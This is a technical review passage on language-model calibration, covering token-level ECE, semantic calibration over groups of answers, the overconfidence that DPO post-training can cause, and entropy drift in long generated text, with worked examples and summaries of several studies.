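More flexible maps can overfit. In an earlier test by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a larger neural network raised the loss of the 31-million-parameter Pythia model on new text by 238 thousandths of a bit per byte. They then used separate documents to decide whether to apply the correction. The correction failed this check for the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, so the measured gain was exactly zero. The smaller and more restrained network in the table later produced gains of 0.44 to 0.65 for the same three models.

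This also makes trends across sizes harder to interpret. If the gain falls as models grow, their calibration error may be shrinking, or the remaining errors may be too complicated for the map to find. The byte-level models discussed earlier provide some evidence that the error shrinks, because detailed corrections are easier to learn for these models, yet the gain was still much smaller in the larger ones.

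### Why size matters more on exam questions

Larger models can be better calibrated than smaller ones on exam questions even if their calibration on ordinary text differs only slightly. Training puts little pressure on a model to correct errors that occur only on rare kinds of text, such as exam questions with lettered answers, so its calibration on these questions depends more on how well it generalises from other text.

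Larger models may generalise better partly because they can follow the answer format. After "Answer:", a model has to predict a letter and connect each letter to its option. A model that couldn't do this would still be calibrated if it gave each of four letters a probability of 0.25. But if it gave "A" a probability of 0.5 on every question, it would be right only about a quarter of the time and have an ECE of about 0.25.

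Solved examples can reduce this kind of error by showing the model what an answer looks like and that the correct letter varies. This may be why they improved calibration in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues. The Qwen3 results also suggest that format matters. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that the smaller models often followed instructions poorly or did not state their confidence. The confidence scores of the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were often close to random guessing.

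If the main advantage of larger models is that they understand the format better, the gap in ECE between small and large models should narrow as the prompt includes more examples. Measuring each model's ECE with several numbers of examples would test this. If the gap stayed the same even with many examples, that would point to another cause.

A model's ECE can also change with its accuracy while its confidence stays the same. If a model has confidence 0.9 on every question and its accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.5 to 0.1. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern when models stated their confidence in words. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Larger models had a lower ECE because their accuracy rose towards this level, not because they stated lower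 confidence.

Stated confidence can behave very differently from the probabilities of answer tokens, so the same thing may not have happened in Kadavath and colleagues' tests. But this result does show that a falling ECE isn't enough to conclude that a model has become better at judging its own uncertainty. The same study found large differences between tasks for a single model. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC's science questions, where its stated confidence needed almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

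Rising accuracy can also make calibration worse. If confidence stays at 50% while accuracy rises from 55% to 85%, the ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.35. This could explain why the more accurate models tested by Liang and colleagues were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, if those models were underconfident. On very easy tasks, high accuracy limits overconfidence, because a model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two percentage points on average.

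Accuracy doesn't fully explain differences in calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between accuracy and ECE across the tasks in BIG-bench. A model can have a low ECE on a hard task if its confidence is also low. Accuracy also can't explain why larger Pythia models had a lower ECE on MMLU, where all sizes were close to chance. Measuring accuracy, average confidence and the recalibration gain on the option probabilities at each size would make it easier to tell these cases apart.

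### Parameters, training text and compute

A trend across model sizes can also reflect differences in training. Kadavath and colleagues trained all four of their models on 850 billion tokens, so the amount of text can't explain their results. But training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so the largest model used about 65 times as much compute as the smallest. Its better calibration could come from having more parameters or from the lower loss that the extra compute made possible.

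The Pythia models share the same training text, but the Delphi models' training text ranges from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens and generally grows with model size. The falling recalibration gain in Delphi could therefore come from more parameters, more text or both.

The byte-level models allow a cleaner comparison because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained each size on several amounts of text. The table compares three models trained on similar amounts. The gains are again in thousandths of a bit per byte, averaged over individual models.

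| Parameters | Training text | Recalibration gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 million | 222 million bytes | 7.17 |
| 2.65 million | 188 million bytes | 3.47 |
| 6.29 million | 157 million bytes | 1.42 |

The larger models had smaller gains despite training on slightly less text. At almost equal compute, a model with 2.65 million parameters trained on 375 million bytes had a gain of 4.15, while one with 6.29 million parameters trained on 157 million bytes had a gain of 1.42. By contrast, training the 2.65-million-parameter model on eight times as much text left its gain almost unchanged.

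In these very small models, the number of parameters seems to affect calibration more than the amount of text does, possibly because a small hidden state limits which combinations of logits a model can produce. An outside correction can adjust every token separately, but a small model may be unable to make the same adjustment. This would fit the loss argument, which predicts good calibration only for corrections the model can represent. It might also explain why Pythia's vector-map gains drop between 160 million and 1 billion parameters and then level off, although nobody seems to have tested this.

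It is less clear whether parameter count itself matters on exam questions. Researchers could compare a small model at the end of training with an earlier checkpoint of a larger model that has the same loss on ordinary text. If both had the same ECE on exam questions, larger models' better calibration would probably come from their lower loss, not directly from their parameter count. Pythia's checkpoints aren't ideal for this comparison because the earlier ones were saved before the learning rate had been fully lowered, a step that usually comes towards the end of training and reduces the loss. A better test would be to train models of several sizes to the same loss and finish lowering the learning rate in every run.

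## Calibration of whole answers rather than single tokens

A model with calibrated token probabilities isn't necessarily calibrated on whole answers to open questions, because many strings can express the same answer. Base models are nevertheless well calibrated when they answer such questions directly. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending the loss argument from single tokens to groups of answers with the same meaning.

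### How calibrated tokens can produce overconfident answers

Suppose each question in a large set has two plausible answers, A and B. A model starts its response with "It's" 50% of the time, with A 35% of the time and with B 15%. After "It's", the model writes A 70% of the time and B 30%. Its total probability for answer A is $0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.7$.

Suppose that the correct responses also start with "It's" half the time, and that A follows it 70% of the time. The model's top token is then perfectly calibrated at both positions. But the other half of the correct responses start with A and B equally often, so A is right only $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.6$ of the time, and the model is ten percentage points overconfident in its answers. Confidence calibration does not detect this error because it checks only the top first token, "It's", and the error is in the first-token probabilities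 of A and B. Checking every token's probability would catch this error, but not one that cancels out between different kinds of question.

### Measuring confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues assign every possible response to a group. For a question $x$, the probability of group $k$ is

$$\pi_k(x) = \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{group } k} p(z \mid x)$$

where $z$ is a complete response. The semantic confidence is the probability of the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group contains the right answer.

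The sum covers too many strings to compute, so the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share in the largest group with the same answer as an estimate. For short answers and worked solutions in mathematics, a program extracted the final answer. Otherwise, the language model Qwen3-14B-Instruct reduced each response to its core answer. On factual questions, the researchers also used the model to identify which answers meant the same thing.

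Sampling can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, the more common one makes up, on average, about 56% of 50 samples and about 62% of 10 samples.

Calibration was measured using SmoothECE with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, which makes the results easier to compare with binned ECE. The fixed width weakens the metric's guarantee, so a SmoothECE of 0.02 ensures only that the distance to calibration is at most 0.07.

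### From miscalibrated answers to a lower loss

A model that is 70% confident but only 60% accurate could lower its loss by giving less probability to every string in its largest group. Multiplying these probabilities by about 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the group's total from 0.7 to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

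Their theorem concerns a whole family of adjustments like this one:

$$p'(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the largest group} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the semantic confidence, and $\tau$ is any function of it with values between −1 and 1. In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is −0.44. The same function could raise the largest group's probability at other confidence levels. According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated over the groups if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its expected loss.

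The proof looks at what a very small adjustment does. Let $y$ be 1 if the largest group is right and 0 if it isn't. As the strength of the adjustment increases from zero, the loss initially changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\tau(c)\,(c - y)]$$

If confidence and accuracy differ at some level, this rate is negative for a $\tau$ that is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident, so the loss falls. If they match at every level, the rate is zero for every $\tau$. Larger adjustments can't lower the loss either, because it is convex in the strength of the adjustment.

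Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Let $E$ be the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, which is ECE without bins. If $\tau$ can range from −4 to 4, the largest possible saving is between $2E^2$ and $4E$. For the model in the example, $E$ is 0.1, so the bounds are 0.02 and 0.4 nats. The actual saving of 0.023 nats is close to the lower bound.

The theorem does not require the groups to reflect meaning. It would also hold if responses were grouped by length or by first letter. Whether pretraining produces calibration over a particular grouping depends on whether the model can learn the corresponding adjustments.

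### Predicting an answer before writing it

A language model can't change the probability of a whole string directly, because it writes one token at a time. To make the adjustment, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\bigr)\, g$$

and then rescale. Here $g$ is the probability that the response will end up in the largest group if the model writes that token next. The table applies this to the first token in the example, where the largest group contains the responses that mean A.

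| First token | Original probability | $g$ | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.6, so the total for A becomes $0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. This isn't the best correction, because the model was already right about what follows "It's", but it lowers the loss, and the argument requires only that.

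The multipliers depend on $c$ and $g$, so the model has to predict which answers it is likely to give before it gives them, but not which answer is correct. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer depends on a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

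Their explanation combines proved and unproved steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment in the family lowers its loss | Proved |
| A model that can predict its own answers needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustments | Proved |
| A model that could represent the adjustments this simply could also learn them easily | Conjectured |
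| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |

The explanation covers only the largest group. Full calibration over all groups would involve a much larger set of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect a model to learn.

### Base models that answer directly

To test the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to give a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer.

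Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short answers or full sentences. The table shows the SmoothECE of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 before and after post-training.

| Parameters | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, short | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
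| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base models were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as when they gave short answers, even though the example sentences in the prompt were deliberately worded in different ways. This supports the idea that calibration depends on an answer's meaning rather than its wording.

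The errors of about 0.94 after post-training are suspiciously large. An overconfident model can have such an error only if it gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. These models may have ignored the short format, causing the program to extract something that wasn't an answer. These three values are therefore not a reliable measure of how much post-training damages calibration.

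### Training with a different loss

The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a loss that isn't proper, but doesn't rule it out. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training with DPO. The first two, trained only with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

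This is what the loss explanation predicts, and it shows that post-training doesn't always harm calibration. But the result comes from only one family of models, and the DPO stage also introduced new data. The earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues used the same training data for every method. They also found that supervised fine-tuning improved discrimination, raising the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.806 to 0.879. However, they measured confidence as the probability of a label or of "Yes" in a self-assessment, not as how often sampled answers agreed.

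The DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ shows why it can cause overconfidence:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the answer's probability divided by its probability before DPO, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant chosen before training. Suppose a model initially gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and people prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the ratio inside the logarithm is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which would give the first answer a probability of 0.98. Training with cross-entropy on data where the first answer occurs 60% of the time and the second 40% would instead give the first a probability of 0.6.

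In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested post-trained versions of Llama, Ministral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. All three were poorly calibrated on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where they had to answer from memory, but well calibrated on SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer.

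Fitting a single temperature to each model's token probabilities improved semantic calibration, and worked better than giving each vocabulary token its own scale and offset or using a small network to choose a temperature at each position. The loss explanation fits this result well, because a large benefit from such a simple correction suggests that these models were no longer close to locally loss-optimal.

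Lamb and colleagues counted the largest group of answers as correct if any of up to four responses drawn from it matched the reference answer. This lenient marking can raise measured accuracy and hide some overconfidence. Using ten samples can have the opposite effect, exaggerating a model's confidence when several answers are almost equally likely. Consistent with this, calibration improved with more samples, though the gains began to level off after about ten.

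Reinforcement learning could also use a reward that takes calibration into account. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that combines the correctness of each sampled answer with how well it agrees with the other samples. Training with this reward changes the distribution of answers, whereas many other methods only train the model to state its confidence in words.

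### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning made base models underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

This pattern can arise when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose each sampled solution to a problem has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, and the wrong solutions all end in different numbers. The most common answer is then almost always right, but it makes up only about 70% of the samples. Moving all the probability to that answer would reduce the log loss by about 0.36 nats per question, far more than in the earlier example.

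Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training doesn't achieve this improvement because the model can't yet tell where its reasoning will lead. To make the adjustment, it would have to favour steps that lead to its most common answer before working out what that answer is. This explains why calibration can fail, but the theory alone doesn't predict that the models will be underconfident. After post-training, models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

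Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reach the more positive conclusion that agreement among ten sampled answers is well calibrated even after long reasoning. They generated 685,000 responses from post-trained models, including reasoning models, on seven datasets of mathematics and science questions. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Nakkiran and colleagues' tests also included written reasoning on mathematics, although Müller, Popovič and colleagues describe those tests as limited to short answers.

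The two results conflict less than they appear to. Nakkiran and colleagues claim that post-training and reasoning can break calibration, not that they always do. In the Qwen3 table, post-training roughly halved the calibration error of the 4-billion-parameter model when it reasoned before answering, and also reduced the error in the two larger models. The remaining errors of 0.10 to 0.15 could count as acceptable in one study and poor in another.

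The studies also measure different things. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately and used the share of responses that judged it correct as the measure of confidence. Their main summary is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when a model is badly calibrated. For example, if accuracy is 20 percentage points below confidence in every bin, the correlation is 1. Müller and colleagues also report ECE and calibration plots, which can reveal such errors.

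Müller and colleagues found that agreement between answers can remain informative even when token probabilities don't. On multiple-choice questions, many post-trained models, though not the Mistral models, gave nearly all the probability to a single letter. A plausible explanation is that these models settle on an answer before giving the letter. A model might reach option A in seven of ten attempts and give its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 every time, so the agreement between attempts would still be 0.7. Their comparison doesn't test this explanation.

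Müller and colleagues excluded base models from their long-answer tests because these models didn't understand the tasks well enough. Lamb and colleagues also tested only post-trained models, so neither study checks the main finding that base models are calibrated when they answer directly.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind their explanation more directly. They added a rank-8 adapter to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Rank 8 means the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices that share a dimension of eight, so the adapter can learn only fairly simple changes.

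They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K training question from the original model, then trained the adapter to produce those answers immediately from the question. In the reasoning condition, it had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\ln p_{\text{adapter}}(\text{answer} \mid x)] - H(\text{answers} \mid x)$$

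where the answers come from the original model and $H$ is their average entropy. The gap is zero if the adapter predicts the original model's distribution of answers perfectly. The test never uses the correct answers, so it can in principle predict whether a model will be calibrated without an answer key.

Across 15 combinations of five models and three response styles, models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. The gap and the calibration error were both large only when models wrote out their reasoning or when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in full sentences.

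Much of this correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, which could affect calibration in other ways. The result for the small model's full-sentence answers is more informative, because response style alone would have suggested good calibration there, but it is a single result on one dataset. A stronger test would be to check whether the same relationship holds across many sets of questions that models answer directly, with more predictable answers in some sets than in others.

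### Size and capability

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error didn't correlate with accuracy, and even models with at most one billion parameters were generally well calibrated. On multiple-choice tests, larger base models are usually better calibrated. This difference fits the earlier suggestion that small models struggle with the lettered format.

Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for scale because developers often don't publish how they trained their models. Accuracy doesn't separate the effects of parameters, training text and specialisation. Their sample includes Qwen models trained specifically for mathematics, which may outperform larger general models on two of the four datasets. In the Qwen3 table, where family and dataset are fixed, the base models' errors don't improve from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. That range is narrow, though, and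 the poor result for the smallest Qwen2.5 model suggests that a model can be too small to predict its own sentences.

Low accuracy can also hide differences between models. A weak model that gives a different wrong answer almost every time has confidence and accuracy near zero, so its calibration error is tiny. This matters most on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

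High accuracy limits the calibration error of overconfident models, which were mostly post-trained, as it does on easy exam questions. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relationship between accuracy and calibration in these models. They also found little relationship in underconfident models, except that calibration error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%.

### Unfamiliar questions and earlier checkpoints

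The theory covers only questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. The model must also be able to recognise which kind of question it is answering. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is easy for their four datasets because the datasets are very different from one another.

They would expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. This exception makes the theory harder to refute, because unfamiliar questions could explain a failure on any dataset. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so unfamiliarity doesn't always prevent calibration. A fair test would estimate how familiar each set of questions is before measuring calibration on it.

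All the models in these experiments had finished pretraining, so the results can't show when semantic calibration develops. Wang and colleagues measured confidence in whole answers at Olmo 3 checkpoints, but they mainly tested whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, not whether it matched accuracy.

Researchers could repeat both the sampling and the adapter test at public checkpoints. If the explanation is right, the model's answers to a given kind of question should become calibrated once it can predict those answers, at any phase of training. Calibration error alone would be misleading for weak early checkpoints, as it can be on SimpleQA, so the test should start once the model repeatedly gives the same answer on a reasonable share of questions.

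## Calibration over long generated texts

A base model with good next-token calibration can still drift when it continues its own text. A single odd token can put the model in an unfamiliar context, where its next prediction may be worse.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a model's loss and entropy on human text are both 2.5 nats per token. When it generates text, each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a token that no person would write there. After such a token, its entropy rises to 6 nats and stays there. After 100 tokens, about 10% of its texts contain such a token, and the average entropy across texts at that point is 2.8 nats. After 1,000 tokens, 63% contain one and the average is 4.7 nats.

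This flaw barely affects calibration or loss on human text. The bad tokens take only 0.1% of the probability, which changes a confidence of 0.8 by less than 0.001 and adds 0.001 nats to the loss per token. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove the flaw, even though it ruins most long generated texts.

*DistillLens* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, separates this build-up from ordinary prediction error. It compares the small model's total error over its own text with the total it would have if the larger model had written every context. For example, if the error is 0.02 nats per token in the larger model's contexts, we would expect 10 nats over 500 tokens, so a total of 15 nats over the small model's own text would be a 50% excess. This measure needs the correct probabilities at every step, which nobody has for human text.

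### Comparing entropy with loss

Entropy calibration avoids that problem by comparing two quantities that researchers can estimate. If $\hat p$ is the model's distribution over whole texts and $p$ is the distribution of human texts, the model is entropy calibrated when

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{entropy of generated text}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{loss on human text}}$$

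Dividing both sides by the length of the text gives values per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the model in the example has an average entropy of about 3.8 nats and a loss of 2.5 nats, so its entropy calibration error is about 1.3 nats per token. An entropy of 2.5 nats is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, and 4.7 nats to choosing among about 110.

Let $H_t$ be the model's average entropy at position $t$ of its own text, $L_t$ its loss at position $t$ of human text, and $H_t^{\text{human}}$ its average entropy when the first $t-1$ tokens are human text. Then

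$$H_t - L_t = \underbrace{(H_t - H_t^{\text{human}})}_{\text{effect of generated context}} + \underbrace{(H_t^{\text{human}} - L_t)}_{\text{next-token miscalibration}}$$

The last term is zero for any model with fully calibrated next-token probabilities. The training loss and the usual tests use only human-written contexts, so they don't measure the other term. A model can therefore be well calibrated on the next token and still have a large entropy calibration error.

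### The first measurements

Braverman, Chen and colleagues were the first to study this kind of calibration, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They started each model on human text, let it generate more than 500 continuations, and measured its entropy at each word. The table compares the 700th generated word with human text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss or entropy, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices. LSTMs are an older kind of network without attention heads.

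| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity at the 700th generated word | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text but the largest rise. Its figures are less certain because OpenAI hadn't released the model's data, so the researchers used New York Times articles instead.

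Braverman and colleagues also proved that a low loss gives little protection against drift. If a model's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then after slight smoothing its entropy and loss can differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\Bigl(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\Bigr)$$

per word, where $T$ is the length of the text and $M$ the size of the vocabulary. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $M = 50{,}000$, this allows a difference of about 15 nats. The highest possible entropy is only 10.8 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their worst case resembles the earlier example, except that the model chooses words completely at random once it has gone wrong.

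### A correction with one parameter

In principle, a single number can fix the mismatch. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of each whole text to a power and rescale:

$$\hat p_\alpha(y) = \frac{\hat p(y)^{1+\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \hat p(y')^{1+\alpha}}$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves probability towards texts to which the model already assigns high probability. At $\alpha = 0$, the derivative of the loss per token with respect to $\alpha$ equals the loss minus the entropy, so a small positive $\alpha$ lowers the loss if the entropy exceeds it. At the best $\alpha$, the derivative is zero and the corrected model's entropy equals its loss.

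A model is therefore entropy calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss. This is another case of local loss optimality, but the correction is very hard for a model to learn. The sum covers every possible text, and applying the correction one token at a time requires knowing how each candidate token would affect everything that follows. Nakkiran and colleagues explain semantic calibration through adjustments that are easy to learn, so their explanation gives no reason to expect entropy calibration.

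Braverman and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute and looks only one word ahead. It adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the following word. In an LSTM, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. The proof for this version covers only a word generated directly after human text, so it doesn't guarantee that a long text will stay stable.

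### Why more data might help only slowly

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang studied whether drift disappears as models grow. They began with a simple model that memorises how often each of $m$ training tokens occurs and generates tokens at those frequencies. The training tokens follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^a$. If the model generates a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount from then on.

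The chance of derailing at each step is the share of the training text made up of tokens that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues' bound on false birthdays uses a similar quantity. A token with probability $p_i$ occurs exactly once with probability $m p_i (1-p_i)^{m-1}$. Summing this over an unlimited vocabulary and dividing by $m$ gives, for large $m$,

$$q \approx C\, m^{1/a - 1}$$

where $C$ depends only on $a$. While few texts have derailed, entropy rises in proportion to $q$ and to the position in the text, so the calibration error shrinks with data at the same rate as $q$.

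Ten times as much data cuts $q$ by 54% when $a = 1.5$ but by only 19% when $a = 1.1$, because at the lower value the extra text introduces new rare tokens almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. Word frequencies in ordinary text have an $a$ close to 1, so $q$ should fall very slowly as data grows. The argument extends to real language models only if the ideas and facts in a text are about as unevenly distributed as its words.

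It is also a strong assumption that a derailed text never recovers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that recovery is impossible if every wrong token counts as an error, but for most language tasks it treats an error as fatal only when it commits the model to the wrong meaning. If the model in the first example had a 1% chance of recovering at each token, the share of derailed texts would level off at about 9% instead of approaching 100%.

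### Measurements from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters

Cao and colleagues then tested 19 base models: seven Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), three Llama 2 models (7 to 70 billion) and five Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum and solutions to programming problems. For each continuation, they received 128 tokens of human text, plus the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one. The test used 5,000 examples of each kind, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample.

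The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, while the entropy of generated text kept rising. To measure the effect of size, the researchers fitted a power law in which calibration error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to an exponent. If the exponent is zero, size makes no difference, and the more negative it is, the faster calibration error falls as models grow.

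| Text | Power-law exponent $a$ | Predicted size exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would roughly halve the error at an exponent of −0.13 and cut it by more than 80% at −0.35. Scale therefore helps considerably on code but is unlikely to solve the problem for ordinary prose. Reducing the error tenfold at an exponent of −0.10 would take a ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

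Drift on prose is somewhat less persistent in the newer families than in the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect this comes from changes in the training data, especially a late stage of pretraining on less varied, higher-quality text. They can't test this because only Pythia's training details are public. No comparable measurement on newer base models seems to have appeared since.

The match between theory and measurement is encouraging but weak. The experiments covered only three kinds of text, so the match depends mostly on the difference between code and prose, which differ in many other ways. For Wikipedia, $a$ is below 1, where the formula for an unlimited vocabulary doesn't apply because the probabilities can't sum to one. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, whereas the experiments varied the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that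 data grows with model size, but all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text.

Pythia's checkpoints would allow a more direct test, because training text increases while the number of parameters stays fixed, and could also show when drift appears during pretraining. In the measurements described earlier, Pythia models had a next-token ECE below two percentage points on web text, so their drift is unlikely to come from poor next-token calibration.

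Entropy calibration also has a limitation, because it compares only averages. In samples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Cao and colleagues found that passages with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data, while those with very high entropy were incoherent. A model that produced both kinds of passage in the right proportion would count as calibrated.

### Why truncation costs diversity

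Developers control drift by changing how they sample tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing them. All three methods reduce the chance of sampling a token that derails the text.

But unlikely tokens also include things that people really write, such as unusual names and surprising turns in a story. If 5% of the tokens in human text fall outside the set that top-p sampling keeps, the model can never produce them, and its loss on human text becomes infinite. Cao and colleagues therefore measure diversity by the loss on human text, with a higher loss meaning less diversity.

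Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text. The temperature needed to make entropy match loss was similar across model sizes, which may be why people truncate the sampling distributions of large models about as much as those of small ones.

A lower temperature also worsens next-token calibration. If a model correctly gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.8, a temperature of 0.8 raises this to 0.85, which makes the model overconfident and adds 0.009 nats to its loss. A single temperature that corrects the average entropy of long texts therefore makes individual predictions worse.

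Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, had a similar effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest models had too little entropy after tuning. In Llama 3 it seemed to increase the calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings. An assistant's long, coherent answers are therefore not evidence that its base model had stopped drifting.

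### Correcting entropy without raising the loss

Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in theory. Their method approximates Braverman and colleagues' one-parameter correction one token at a time:

$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\; e^{-\alpha_t F(y_{\le t})}$$

Here $F$ is the future entropy, the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses $y_t$. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but the future entropy is 2 nats after one and 6 nats after the other. With $\alpha_t = 0.2$, their probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. Ordinary temperature scaling would leave both at 0.5 because it doesn't depend on future entropy.

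The procedure starts at the last position and works backwards, since future entropy depends only on later steps. At each position it chooses the $\alpha_t$ that gives the lowest loss on human text. Setting $\alpha_t$ to zero would leave that step unchanged, so the loss can't rise. If the predictions of future entropy are off by at most $\delta$ on average, and each $\alpha_t$ is fitted essentially exactly, the remaining calibration error is at most $2\delta$ per token.

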